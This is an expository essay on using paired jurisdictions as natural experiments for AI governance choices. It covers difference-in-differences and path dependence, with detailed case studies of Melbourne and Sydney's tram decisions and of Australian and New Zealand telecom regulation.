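# Paired Jurisdictions as Natural Experiments for Early AI Governance Choices

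## What comparing two places can show

A paired comparison of jurisdictions is a study of two cities, states or countries that resembled each other, met the same technology at about the same time, and made different choices about it. Political scientists and economists use such pairs to work out what a policy did, because they cannot observe the same place with and without the policy over the same period. The method can also be used for AI governance. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks while its neighbours did not, and Colorado passed a law on discrimination by AI systems while other states rejected similar bills. Anyone advising the next government will want to know what each choice caused and whether the effect will last. It is too early to say much about lasting effects for AI, so it helps to study older technologies too, such as trams, telephone networks and nuclear power, which have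 decades of history.

The effect of a policy on the place where it applied, the *treated jurisdiction*, is the difference between what happened there and what would have happened had that place chosen otherwise. Nobody can observe that alternative, called the *counterfactual*, so researchers estimate it from what happened in another place, the *comparison jurisdiction*.

Confounders and spillovers can make the comparison misleading. A *confounder* is something that influenced both the policy choice and the later outcome, which can make the policy appear to have an effect it didn't have. A city with many software firms may regulate AI early because of them, and its later growth may be due entirely to those firms. A *spillover* is an effect of one place's policy on the other place. Firms may move across the border, users may find a workaround, or a company may apply the stricter rule everywhere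 because offering two versions of a product costs more than offering one. The comparison jurisdiction then no longer shows what would have happened without the policy.

In a true experiment, the researcher makes two groups equivalent by random assignment and then exposes one of them to a policy. In a *natural experiment*, events outside the researcher's control expose some places to the policy and not others, in a way close to chance. A referendum decided by very few votes comes close to this, but a law that passed easily after 20 years of campaigning does not, since whatever sustained the campaign probably also affected the outcome being studied. Most real pairs lie somewhere in between, so calling them natural experiments tends to overstate the role of chance. In *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (1971) called the comparison of a few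 cases "a very imperfect substitute" for a true experiment.

### Why two places never differ in one respect only

A paired comparison relies on what the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, called the method of difference. If two cases match in every circumstance except one, and an outcome appears in only one of them, the circumstance that differs is the cause, or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill tried the method on a question debated in his day, whether protective tariffs make a nation rich. The test would require two nations with the same natural advantages, kind of people, habits, opinions and laws, but different tariffs.

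Mill thought that two nations could not, even in principle, differ only in commercial policy. If they matched in everything else, they "would agree also in that", because differences in law are "effects of pre-existing causes". If only one nation has a tariff, some difference in its position, interests or opinions led to it, and that difference can also affect wealth in other ways. Adding more nations helps less than one might hope. Suppose a protectionist nation is richer than two free-trading ones, and has the same soil as one of them and the same institutions as the other. Neither soil nor institutions alone can then explain its greater wealth. But wealth has many causes that work together, and the protectionist nation may be the only one of the three with both that soil and those institutions.

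No later method has solved this problem. Mill wanted proof from comparison alone, but later researchers mostly settle for narrowing the list of possible causes. *The Comparative Method* (Collier, 1993) summarises one approach from Lijphart, called the "most similar" design or comparable-cases strategy, in which the researcher picks cases that match on many variables outside the study and differ on the one under study. A feature that both places share cannot by itself explain a difference between them.

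Suppose five factors, A to E, might cause an outcome P. P occurs in a place with A, B, C and D, but not in a place with only A, B and D, so C looks like the cause. According to *Paired comparisons*, an essay on the work of the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, this inference holds only if the five factors are the only possible causes and the cause always produces the outcome, not just more often than not. Even then, C may cause P only in combination with A. Sorting out the role of all five factors could take 32 places, one for each combination (2⁵). Lijphart called this problem "many variables, small number of cases".

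Tarrow's early research on Italy suggests a better use for a pair. The north and the south shared a national government and a language, yet the Communist Party won support in the north and kept failing in the south. Tarrow expected to explain this by large structures, such as the north's industrial workforce and the south's poor peasantry. He later decided that such explanations were too remote from the events, and that "brokerage", in which go-betweens connect separate groups, would have explained more. The comparison narrowed the search for a cause, but supporting a causal claim required tracing the steps within each region.

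Which pair to choose depends on the claim being tested. To test whether a rule causes an outcome, the natural choice is two similar places, one with the rule and one without. To test whether the rule is necessary for the outcome, Rachel Gisselquist, in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development*, recommends starting from places where the outcome occurred and checking whether any of them lacked the rule, since one such place would refute the claim. A pair chosen because its policies and outcomes already fit a theory does not test that theory.

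The outcomes of recent AI rules are not yet known. Two similar places with different rules may end up with the same result. That would be evidence against the rule being the decisive cause, but it would not show what produced the result. Gisselquist also considers a single pair, even an elegant one, a poor tool for judging several rival theories against each other.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

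Mill asked for two nations alike in everything. A researcher can ask for less: two places that would have *changed* alike. This is the idea behind *difference-in-differences*, the change in the treated place (A) minus the change in the comparison place (B) over the same period:

effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

In an invented example, City A starts to license delivery robots and City B does not. The table shows the number of firms that run robots in each city.

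| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City A (licences) | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| City B (no licences) | 30 | 48 | +18 |

After City A introduced licensing, it grew from 40 firms to 46, while City B grew from 30 to 48. The difference between these changes is (46 − 40) − (48 − 30) = −12, which means City A has 12 fewer firms than the 58 it would have reached if it had added as many as City B. Someone who looked only at City A's growth might conclude that licensing did no harm, and comparing the cities only afterwards would show a gap of just two firms.

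This estimate relies on the *parallel trends* assumption that, without the policy, both cities would have changed by the same amount. The subtraction removes differences that stay the same before and after the policy, such as City A's head start of ten firms, but not differences that affect the trend, so a smaller form of Mill's objection remains. For example, City A may have introduced licences because its pavements were already crowded, in which case growth there would have slowed anyway.

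The estimated effect of the licences also depends on whether growth is measured in firms or as a percentage. City B grew by 18 firms, or 60%. If City A would have added the same number of firms without licences, the licences reduced its total by 12. If it would have grown at the same rate, it would have reached 64 firms, and the licences reduced its total by 18. Researchers can't check which assumption is right because they can't observe City A without licences. They should check whether the two cities followed similar trends in earlier years, but that doesn't guarantee the similarity would have continued.

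Spillovers can make the formula count the same firms twice. Suppose four of City B's new firms left City A to escape the licence. City B would have grown by 14 without them, so City A was heading for 54 and its true loss is 8. The formula gives 12 because it counts the four movers both as missing from City A and as growth in City B. An *anticipation effect*, a change in behaviour before a rule takes effect because people expect it, distorts the "before" figure. If firms rushed to set up before licensing began, City A's starting figure of 40 was already too high.

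Researchers also can't tell from four numbers whether a difference arose by chance. The gap between two cities can change by 12 firms for reasons unrelated to policy, and judging how likely that is requires data from more places or more years. Where no single place is a good match, researchers sometimes build a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several untreated places that matches the treated place before the policy.

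### Why an early choice might last

An estimate of this kind covers a fixed period. Expecting the effect to last requires a reason why the two places would not drift back together. The reason usually offered is *path dependence*, in which early steps make later departures from them harder or less likely. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) uses the term for sequences of change in which remote events, including accidents, have an important influence on the outcome. For political science, *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) narrows the term from "history matters" to processes in which each step in one direction makes the next step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder.

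His illustration is an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two in three; after two reds it is three in four. A hundred runs of this process will probably settle at a hundred different stable mixtures. Early draws affect the mixture far more than late ones, because once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more draw shifts the mixture by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

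In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled a choice between two technologies that each improve as more people adopt them. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version. Half the adopters start out valuing technology X at 10 and technology Y at 8, and the other half do the reverse. Every ten adoptions add 1 to a technology's value. At first people choose the technology they prefer, so the shares depend on the order in which people happen to arrive. Once X leads by more than 20 adoptions, even the people who prefer Y do better with X, and everyone chooses X from then on.

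Arthur traced such lock-in to four sources, which Pierson applies to politics. Large set-up costs give people a reason to stay with one option. People get better at using an option with practice. Coordination (or network) effects make an option more useful to each person as others adopt it. People also back the option they expect to win, which helps it win.

David's example is the QWERTY keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, there could not have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States. Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and teachers taught it on QWERTY machines. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Rival manufacturers could change their keyboards cheaply, while retraining typists was expensive, so the main producers of competing designs switched to QWERTY between 1895 and 1905.

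Politics adds further reasons for rules to persist. A law binds even its opponents, who cannot switch to an alternative as dissatisfied customers can. People who gain authority under a rule can use it to change other rules in their own favour. Groups that benefit from a policy organise around it and, having made that effort, tend to stay organised. A politician who reverses a policy faces the drawbacks now, while the benefits may arrive under a successor. Legislators sometimes deliberately make their rules hard to undo, to constrain the next government.

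Pierson objects to the common practice of calling all this "sunk costs". To an economist, a sunk cost is money already spent, which should not affect the next decision. But skills and organisations built around a rule still yield benefits, and abandoning the rule means having to build new ones.

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people confuse three claims about whether a surviving choice is a bad one. The first is that an early choice can bind for decades and do no harm, as when one of two equally good video formats happens to win. The second is that people can come to regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. The third is that nobody took a better option that was known and feasible, and only this is a failure that someone could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such failures to be rare in markets, because the owner of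 a better technology can profit by, for example, selling it below cost at the start to win early adopters.

Liebowitz and Margolis also challenged the QWERTY story itself. David had relied on US Navy tests in which typists recovered the cost of retraining on the rival Dvorak keyboard within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the evidence for such a large advantage was dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six percent at most.

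The defenders conceded part of the criticism. David replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. Pierson argued that the market remedies hardly exist in politics, where nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. Liebowitz and Margolis seem right on the narrower point. A regulator's survival for 40 years is evidence of durability but very weak evidence of merit or harm.

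The survival of an early decision is also weaker evidence of path dependence than it looks. Voters who distrusted a technology 40 years ago may still distrust it, and would make the same choice today. In that case the policy persists because of their distrust, which is Mill's pre-existing cause, rather than because of the earlier decision. Showing path dependence requires identifying the costs, skills or interests that the decision itself created.

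Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a *critical juncture* as a relatively short period in which decisions are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period must be short relative to what follows it. A decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for one a year later. This is a reason for caution about applying the term to AI laws that are only a few years old. A critical juncture can also end without change, as when a government seriously considers a ban and then drops it. Leaving out such cases biases the comparison.

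Capoccia and Kelemen also emphasize the role of power. French authorities introduced a keep-right rule in Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe. Arthur, by contrast, had imagined drivers on an island settling on one side of the road by accident.

### Four things that can last

A juncture can be critical for one institution without affecting those around it, so whether a choice lasted is too coarse a question. *Durability*, or how long a choice lasts, has at least four layers.

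An early governance choice can persist in four layers. The first is the rule itself, which a legislature can repeal or quietly amend. The second is the body that runs it, such as a regulator or a licensing office. Organisations can last a long time: Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's count of the largest American voluntary associations, in which 10 of the 40 founded before 1900 still had more than about 1% of the population as members a century or more later. The third layer is what people built under the rule, such as track, power stations, software and trained staff. The fourth is the gap in outcomes between the two places.

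One of these layers can outlast another. None of the early nineteenth-century equipment built to the standard railway gauge is still in use, as Puffert notes, yet the gauge survives because new wheels have to fit existing track, and vice versa. Equipment can also outlast a decision, as when a parliament reverses its position on a power station that is already built. The gap in outcomes can close while the rule stays in force, if the other place copies the rule or companies apply it everywhere. It can also persist after repeal, if firms that left never come back. A researcher who checks only whether the statute is still in force will miss most of this.

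For any pair of jurisdictions, then, there are four questions to ask:

- How alike were the two places before they chose, and were they already moving in the same direction?
- How near to chance was the choice? A narrow vote or an accident of timing is worth more here than a long list of similarities, because it weakens the link between the policy and whatever else set the places apart.
- What crossed the border afterwards: firms, users, workarounds, or the rule itself?
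- What remained, layer by layer, and for how long?

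## Keeping or removing trams: Melbourne and Sydney

In the mid-twentieth century, Australia's two largest cities, Sydney and Melbourne, had to decide what to do with their large tram networks. Car ownership was rising, British and American cities were scrapping their trams, and Australian motoring organisations wanted the tracks removed. Sydney closed its last line in February 1961. Melbourne kept its trams and now has the largest network in the world. How long each choice lasted is easier to establish than how it affected people's travel habits, because several of the factors that saved Melbourne's trams could also have affected travel in other ways.

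### The two networks before the choice

Sydney had the larger network. Matheson (2024), in *Sydney Tramway Network*, gives 291.7 km of line in January 1923 and a record 404.6 million journeys in 1944–45. The fleet's 1930s peak is usually put at about 1,600 cars, but Matheson counts at most 1,535 on the register. Gilmore and Spearritt, in *From the Bradfield Plan to Transurban’s Tollways*, report that around 1930 more than 90% of Sydney's people lived within a 15-minute walk of a tram or train line.

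Melbourne adopted electric trams late because its cable trams worked so well. A private company built the large cable network between 1885 and 1891, with trams that gripped a moving cable under the street. *The development and retention of Melbourne's trams* (Turnbull 2001) dates the first electric trams in Swanston Street, in the city centre, to 1926, a generation after Sydney's. The Melbourne and Metropolitan Tramways Board, which the state of Victoria set up in 1919 to run almost all the city's tramways, carried out the conversion, and the last cable trams ran in 1940. In 1949–50 the board's trams and buses carried 263 million passengers.

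### How Sydney closed its network

In 1948 the premier of New South Wales brought in three transport executives from London. Their 1949 report recommended phasing out the trams by 1960 and buying double-decker buses, which they expected to ease congestion and save money. The state government accepted the recommendations in principle. In 1953 its transport minister announced that it would order no more trams and replace every tram service with buses, as Museums of History NSW's *Shooting Through* recounts. The state's motoring association, the NRMA, had campaigned for this change and welcomed the announcement.

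Money was also a factor. The federal government had taken over the state's power to tax incomes during the war, and Gilmore and Spearritt describe a state government short of cash that prioritized water supply and public housing. To win over the powerful tramway union, the government had to guarantee all the union's members jobs on the new buses.

The government also tried to make closures irreversible. It closed the Watsons Bay line in 1949, but public protest forced it to reopen the line the following year. After that, its policy was to remove the wires and tracks within 24 hours of the last tram. According to Museums of History NSW, the purpose was to nullify protests from the affected communities. Sometimes workers just tarred over the rails. Most of the network was still running at the start of 1957, but four years later all of it had gone.

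### How Melbourne nearly did the same

Melbourne nearly switched to buses before Sydney did. In 1938 the Board's chairman, Hector Bell, visited London and was so impressed by its latest double-decker bus that he telegraphed home to stop planning for electric trams on Bourke Street, which had the last cable lines. Double-deckers took over there in 1940 and did badly. According to Turnbull, the buses loaded slowly through a single rear entrance, people making short trips didn't want to climb the stairs, the old cable tracks still in the road shook the bus bodies, and the buses couldn't handle wartime crowds.

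By 1943 the Board had decided to put trams back in Bourke Street after the war. The premier of Victoria halted the preparations in December 1948 and asked for an urgent report on trams, trolleybuses and buses. Two months later he approved the trams, partly because they needed no imported materials. They began running in 1955 and 1956, while Sydney was preparing to close its lines.

Turnbull argues that if the buses had succeeded, Melbourne might have built no more tramways and gradually converted the rest to buses. The buses' failure is the closest this history comes to chance, because a trial in peacetime, on a resurfaced street, with a bus that had a second door, could easily have gone better. It was still far from random assignment, since a busy street with room for trams was always going to be a hard test for buses.

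The trams' future remained uncertain after the Bourke Street decision. In 1967 the Victorian Chamber of Manufacturers was still calling on the authorities to remove them. No official transport plan recommended keeping them until 1969, and in 1971 the state's transport minister admitted having doubted their future a few years earlier. P. Cole, whom Turnbull quotes, thought the simplest explanation for their survival might be that "no one in authority ever decided to get rid of them".

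### Testing the explanations

One explanation is financial. Jones points out in *Fares please! An economic history of the Melbourne & Metropolitan Tramways Board* that the Board's founding law required a generous sinking fund (money set aside regularly to repay debt or replace worn-out assets), with realistic provisions for depreciation, while Sydney's tramways had nothing similar. Both systems carried record crowds during the 1940s. Melbourne made a profit and kept its assets in good condition, but Sydney lost money on every passenger because its worn-out cars and track needed so much maintenance. Sydney also had no reserves for repairs after the war. By the 1950s, Jones argues, Victoria could not afford to close the trams because it would have had to write off infrastructure worth more than A$25 million and cover the Board's outstanding loans.

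The debt part of this argument is weaker than it looks. The lenders were owed their money whether or not the trams ran, and a generous sinking fund should have made the remaining debt easier to pay off. At most, the write-off made closure embarrassing for a government that would also have had to pay for new buses. The part about physical condition is more convincing. Sydney faced a large bill whether it kept its trams or switched to buses, and buses looked cheaper, while Melbourne could keep using the system it had.

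Another explanation is that the Board was financially independent and fairly free of day-to-day political direction, whereas in Sydney a minister announced the end of the trams. But the premier's intervention in 1948 shows that the Board's independence had limits, since he could stop its most important project and might have cancelled it.

Many people credit Robert Risson, an engineer and army general who chaired the Board from 1949 to 1970, with keeping Melbourne's trams. Risson defended trams in public, insisted on comparing the cost of a new bus system with that of keeping the existing tram system, and had most of the track relaid in concrete. According to The New Electric Railway Journal's *A Fair Go for the Streetcar* (1995), even motorists liked the smooth surface. But the premier had approved the Bourke Street trams eight months before Risson took over. Risson had come from the Brisbane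 tramways, and *The decline and ultimate abandonment of the Brisbane tramway system* (Turnbull, 2002) suggests that he may have moved because Melbourne's network seemed more secure. If so, Melbourne had a strong defender of trams partly because its trams already had good prospects.

The tramway union also unintentionally helped keep the trams. It insisted on a crew of two even for a 41-seat bus. A tram with the same crew had 48 seats and much more standing room, so switching to buses would not have saved on wages.

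Network age is the explanation that best fits the other Australian capitals. The table shows when each state capital got electric trams (for Melbourne, in the city centre) and when it closed them. The dates come from Turnbull and from Matheson's *The Decline of Trams in Australian Capital Cities* (2020).

| City | Electric trams from | Closed | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobart | 1893 | 1960 | 67 |
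| Brisbane | 1897 | 1969 | 72 |
| Sydney | 1899 | 1961 | 62 |
| Perth | 1899 | 1958 | 59 |
| Adelaide | 1909 | 1958, except one line | 49 |
| Melbourne | 1926 | Kept | – |

Melbourne was the last city to electrify its trams and the only one to keep its network. Its newer cars and track needed less spending in the 1950s, when the pressure to close was strongest. But age can't fully explain the outcomes, because among the five cities that closed their trams, Adelaide electrified last and was one of the first two to close, while Brisbane electrified early and kept its trams the longest. A more modest claim is that having a newer system gave Melbourne more time. If its central electric lines had lasted only as long as Adelaide's, they would have closed in 1975, and by then opinion had turned against closures.

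Geography is the remaining possible explanation. Melbourne is generally flatter than Sydney or Brisbane, which reduces wear on cars and track, and many of its streets are wide enough to separate trams from other traffic. Wide streets alone were not enough to save Adelaide's trams, but they may have helped in Melbourne in combination with a newer network or an independent board.

### Brisbane as a third city

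Brisbane is a useful check because for a few years its trams seemed to have a better future than Melbourne's. Between 1947 and 1952 the city extended lines and built new cars, modernising its system in some respects ahead of Melbourne. Its track was also in good order, largely thanks to Risson. Brisbane still lost its trams, so recent investment and good track were not enough to save a network.

Brisbane lacked a modern fleet. Turnbull notes that some of its original nineteenth-century trams ran daily into the 1950s, and that construction of new ones stopped in the mid-1950s. In September 1962 a fire at the Paddington depot destroyed about 65 trams. The city council, under Lord Mayor Clem Jones, could have built replacements in its own workshops, but it ordered 340 buses instead. It announced the closure of the tram system in June 1968, and the last tram ran in April 1969.

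The fire was an accident, but its effect depended on a council that was already losing interest in trams. Brisbane also can't show which of Melbourne's advantages mattered most, because it differed from Melbourne in several of them at once. Like Sydney, it had electrified early, was hillier than Melbourne, and left the decision to elected politicians. Adding a third city rules out explanations specific to Sydney, such as its London advisers, but most of the others remain possible.

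### What happened to travel

Private vehicles accounted for 13% of trips in Sydney in 1946–47, 47% in 1960 and 87% in 1981, according to Gilmore and Spearritt. Over the same period, public transport trips fell from 850 million a year to 457 million, while the population more than doubled. The loss of the trams does not fully explain these changes. The share of trips by car had more than tripled before the last line closed, and Melbourne's Board kept its trams running but its passenger numbers still fell from 263 million in 1949–50 to 133 million in 1969–70.

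These figures can't produce a difference-in-differences estimate. Sydney's include trains and Melbourne's don't, and they cover different years. Even with matching data, a researcher would have to deal with the confounders among the explanations above:

- Streets and terrain are the most serious, because they never go away. Wide, flat streets helped Melbourne's trams survive, but they also make driving easier, so they could raise or lower car use.
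- The union's crewing rule made buses expensive to run, which could have affected how many services Melbourne offered and how many people used them.
- The Board ran buses as well as trams, and Risson had a seat on the steering committee that planned transport for the whole city. Both could have changed travel habits even if the trams had gone.
- Newer trams probably attracted more passengers before anyone made a choice, though this advantage would have faded as the fleet aged.

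The sinking fund is less of a problem, because an accounting rule from the Board's founding could hardly have affected how people travelled in 1980 except through the condition of the Board's own trams and buses. But only Melbourne had the rule, so researchers can't use it to separate the effect of keeping trams from the effects of Melbourne's other differences from Sydney.

*In Search of Lost Trams* (Lahoorpoor and Levinson, 2022) compares Sydney's public transport in 1925 and 2020 rather than comparing Sydney with Melbourne. The study digitised Sydney's 1925 timetables and calculated how many people could reach Central Station within a given time, using the 2016 population for both years. More people could reach Central on the 2020 network than on the trams and trains of 1925 for almost every journey time except ten minutes. The study concludes that replacing trams with buses has not generally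 reduced access to the city centre. However, keeping the central tram lines alongside today's trains would have improved access for trips of up to half an hour.

This is evidence against the view that Sydney crippled its public transport by removing its trams, but it omits two factors that could matter a great deal. People might have settled in different places if the trams had stayed, and buses may attract fewer riders than trams even if they reach as many people. The buses that replaced Sydney's trams shared the road with cars, so their journey times became less reliable as traffic grew.

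### Why removal is harder to reverse

Melbourne's network now has 24 routes covering about 250 km. Another authority took over the functions of the Board that defended it in 1983, according to eMelbourne, an online encyclopedia of the city, so the tracks have outlasted the Board by more than 40 years. Keeping the trams has had drawbacks. Turnbull, writing in 2001, described a 1920s-style system that was slow in modern traffic, and thought it had drawn money and services to the inner suburbs at the expense of the outer ones.

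Sydney began rebuilding in 1997, with a light rail line along a disused goods railway. It now has four lines that total 48.8 km. Two of them share much of their track, so the network is closer to 37 km long, about an eighth of what the city had in 1923. Passengers made 47.7 million journeys in 2025–26, also about an eighth of the wartime peak.

Most of the cost came from two projects. The first was a 12 km line from the city centre to the south-eastern suburbs, partly along an old tram reservation. Its budget was A$1.6 billion in 2013, according to SBS's *Light rail audit puts govt under pressure*. The Audit Office of NSW's *CBD South East Sydney Light Rail* reports that the state approved A$2.1 billion in 2015 and that the final cost exceeded A$3.1 billion. The second, also 12 km long, opened in the western centre of Parramatta in December 2024. The NSW Government describes it as part of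 a A$2.875 billion program that also paid for road works and new bridges. The two projects total almost A$6 billion for 24 km, or about A$250 million per kilometre.

Not all of this cost comes from closing the trams, since Sydney would otherwise have spent 60 years maintaining the track and replacing the cars, as Melbourne did. But Sydney has had to pay for construction through a built-up city, and some of the space it gave up is no longer available. The Opera House stands on the site of a tram depot, and the two tram tracks on the Harbour Bridge became traffic lanes. Rebuilding also created a new obstacle, because the 30-year concession for the 1997 line gave its private operator significant control over extensions. The state removed that restriction only by buying the operator's owner in 2012.

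Keeping the trams was therefore easier to reverse than removing them, because a city can close its network in any later year but must pay to rebuild one it has removed. This left Melbourne free to change its mind, but it also made the trams' survival less secure, since any later budget or change of government could have led to their closure. With a hypothetical 5% chance of closure each year, the trams would have had only a 36% chance of lasting 20 years (0.95²⁰). Their survival in 1970 was the result of many decisions, or failures to decide, rather than a single choice in the 1950s.

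The asymmetry favors delay when a government is unsure and waiting is cheap. Turnbull thinks Brisbane's trams could well have survived to this day if they had lasted a few more years, until the energy crisis of the 1970s and the revival of light rail. But Brisbane would have had to replace the trams lost in the fire and many other old ones. Melbourne could wait at much lower cost. It put no new trams into service for 17 years after 1956.

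## With or without a telecoms regulator: Australia and New Zealand

Around 1990, Australia and New Zealand both opened their state telephone monopolies to competition. Australia set up a specialist regulator to oversee this, while New Zealand relied on general competition law and the courts. New Zealand abandoned that approach in 2001. A statute is far easier to replace than a tram network, so this pair can show whether an early choice of rules has effects that outlast the rules.

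### Two ways to open a monopoly

On 1 April 1989 New Zealand became the first OECD country to allow full competition in every part of telecommunications, according to its government's account in the OECD's *Competition in Telecommunications* (1996). New companies needed no licence. In 1990 the government sold the former monopoly, Telecom, to a consortium led by two American phone companies. A rival could sue under section 36 of the Commerce Act 1986, which prohibited a dominant firm from using its position to keep competitors out.

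Officials called this "light-handed" regulation, but Telecom still had to disclose its agreements with rivals. Under the "Kiwi Share", a special share that the government kept, it also had to offer households free local calls and could not normally raise their line rentals faster than inflation. As a last resort, ministers could impose price controls.

Australia opened its market in stages. Its reforms began in 1988 and created a specialist regulator, the Australian Telecommunications Authority (AUSTEL). In 1991 the government sold a licence to one general competitor, Optus, to challenge the state-owned incumbent, now called Telstra. A third company received a mobile licence in 1992, and other firms could only resell the carriers' services. In July 1997 the government removed the limit on the number of carriers and put the general competition authority, the ACCC, in charge of access to networks.

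The two countries therefore differed in at least three ways: whether they had a regulator, how many rivals could enter, and who owned the incumbent. Any of these could explain a later difference in prices or competition. New Zealand's choice was also far from random. *A Pendulous Progression* (Howell, 2007) reports that New Zealand considered an Australian-style regulator and an American-style break-up and rejected both. The country was liberalising its whole economy after a crisis in 1984, and regulation costs more per customer in a small country.

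### Why a rival needs the incumbent's network

A new phone company is of little use if its customers can call only each other, so it needs *interconnection*, the arrangement that lets customers of one network call customers of another. It may also need the incumbent's wires to reach its own customers. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand noted in *Commerce Commission v Telecom Corporation of New Zealand Limited* (2009) that duplicating the national copper network would have been uneconomic. The incumbent has little reason to help. A Reason Foundation policy study concludes from New Zealand's experience that a company whose network already reaches almost everyone gains nothing by connecting a start-up on its own territory.

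Much then depends on the price of interconnection. Telecom wanted to use the Baumol–Willig rule, which compensates the incumbent for the profit it loses when a customer leaves:

access price = cost of providing access + profit lost on the customer

Suppose Telecom charges a business $30 a month for a line that costs it $12 for the network and $8 for billing and service, leaving a profit of $10. Under the rule, a rival pays Telecom $22, which is the $12 network cost plus the $10 profit. A rival that handles billing and service for $7 can charge $29 and win the customer, but one that spends $9 cannot compete. The rule therefore admits only rivals that are more efficient than Telecom at the work they take over.

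Telecom gets its $10 either way. If that money covers losses on the household lines that the Kiwi Share obliged it to serve, Telecom has a reasonable case for keeping it. If the money is monopoly profit, the rule protects that profit from competition. Outsiders could not tell how much of the $10 was which, because Telecom did not have to disclose the cost of its Kiwi Share obligations.

### Clear against Telecom

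Clear Communications, whose owners included the American company MCI and Bell Canada's parent company, began selling long-distance calls in May 1991 after agreeing terms with Telecom fairly easily. Clear then tried to enter the local market for business customers, and offered to pay only the extra cost that its calls imposed on Telecom. Telecom insisted on pricing by the Baumol–Willig rule, and Clear sued in August 1991.

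The High Court accepted Telecom's rule in December 1992. The Court of Appeal rejected it the following year because the rule built monopoly profits into the price of access (Blanchard 1994, *Telecommunications regulation in New Zealand*). On 19 October 1994 the Privy Council (1994), the London court that then heard New Zealand's final appeals, reversed the Court of Appeal and ruled for Telecom.

According to Howell, the Privy Council reasoned that any firm in a competitive market would charge for its lost revenue, so Telecom had not misused its dominance. It also expected competition from Clear to erode any monopoly profits over time. That seems optimistic, because in the example above Telecom would collect $10 for every customer it lost, so it would have little reason to cut its price in response to a cheaper rival. The Privy Council's fallback was that ministers could impose price controls.

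After the ruling, Clear still refused to pay on Telecom's terms, and the courts had no power to write a contract for the two companies. The High Court had said, "This Court is not a regulatory agency." The prime minister eventually warned both chief executives that the government would impose an agreement if they could not reach one. The companies signed a five-year contract in March 1996, more than four and a half years after Clear first sued.

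Optus had a much easier start. A ministerial determination in 1991 set its initial interconnection charges, based on Telstra's costs plus a commercial return, and AUSTEL could arbitrate if later negotiations failed. Optus opened in June 1992. The long delay in New Zealand is the effect most confidently attributed to its choice to have no telecoms regulator, because at each step nobody with the power to set a price was willing to use it. The dispute ended only when ministers threatened to act as a regulator would have.

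### Competition and prices in the 1990s

The delay made surprisingly little difference between the two markets. Clear won about 20% of national long-distance calls and 23% of international calls in its first five years. By late 1995, after three and a half years, Optus had about 14% of the long-distance markets it contested. Neither country had much competition in local calls. Clear connected its first independent local customer in 1994, while Optus served only large customers in city business districts. Optus thought its own local network would cost too much at first, and the regulated charges gave it little reason to resell Telstra's local calls.

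Both incumbents remained dominant. Telstra still had nearly 75% of Australia's market revenue in 1998, according to the Productivity Commission's *International Benchmarking of Australian Telecommunications Services* (1999). Barton wrote in the *New Zealand Herald* in 2000 that a report commissioned by Clear put Telecom's share of New Zealand's market at 75%.

The evidence on prices is harder to interpret. Howell calculates that the price of a bundle of household line rental and calls fell by 35% in New Zealand between 1991 and 2001, compared with 17% across the OECD between 1990 and 2001. Nearly all other OECD countries had specialist rules, so she sees no evidence that the light-handed approach did worse. But Telecom cut its workforce from 26,500 in 1987 to 8,900 in 1995, and a regulated Telecom might have passed on the same savings. The Deane Endowment Trust funded Howell's study, and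 she thanks Roderick Deane, a former chief executive of Telecom, in the acknowledgements.

Interested parties also drew opposite conclusions from the same data. The Productivity Commission's *Telecommunications prices and price changes* (1999) put Australia's prices in June 1999 at about average among the better-performing OECD countries. Clear's consultants used the commission's figures to show that local calls cost households 42% more in New Zealand than in Finland. Telecom replied that New Zealand was the third cheapest country for a full basket of household services. Both claims could be true, since Clear had picked out single services.

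Another estimate, by the consultant Henry Ergas and reported by the NZ Herald, put the average household's gain since 1997 at A$20.72 a month in New Zealand and A$8.38 in Australia. Ergas's firm had also worked for Telstra, which had an obvious interest in lighter regulation. Isolating the regulator's effect would require, among other things, evidence of parallel trends before 1989. That would be hard to find because prices under a state monopoly reflected political decisions as well as costs.

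### An accidental boost for the internet

The 1996 contract had a large effect that neither company expected. For calls between the two networks, the caller's company paid the other a fee per minute. Clear paid Telecom two cents, plus another cent towards the Kiwi Share and other network costs, while Telecom paid Clear one cent, rising to two. These terms suited Telecom as long as people mostly made voice calls, because most of those calls ended on its much larger network.

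Dial-up internet calls could last for hours, and they went only from the customer to the internet provider. Clear therefore signed up internet providers and shared its fees with them. A household online for 700 hours a month could cost Telecom $840 in fees but paid only about $30 in line rental. Telecom could not charge for the calls because the Kiwi Share made them free.

Providers passed some of the money on to customers. By 1999 New Zealand had 13% more internet users per person than Australia, and its prices were about 30% lower. This advantage seems to go back to the choices of 1989–1991, but it depended on both free local calls and a privately negotiated contract, so it is weak evidence of how well competition law works in general.

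Telecom stopped most of the losses in 1999 by introducing a dialling prefix, 0867. Calls with the prefix were free for customers, but internet providers that used it gave up their share of the fees. The Commerce Commission, New Zealand's competition authority, announced in 2000 that it would sue Telecom. The Commission lost in the High Court in 2008 and again on appeal in August 2009, by which time broadband had largely replaced dial-up.

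### How New Zealand reversed its choice

A Labour-led government took office after the November 1999 election and ordered an inquiry into the industry. The Telecommunications Act 2001 introduced specialist regulation, and a Telecommunications Commissioner within the Commerce Commission began work in 2002. In 2004 the government required Telecom to sell rivals a limited form of wholesale broadband. Two years later it mandated *unbundling*, which lets rivals rent the copper line to a customer's home and connect it to their own equipment. In 2007 it imposed operational separation, which required Telecom to run its network separately from its wholesale and retail businesses.

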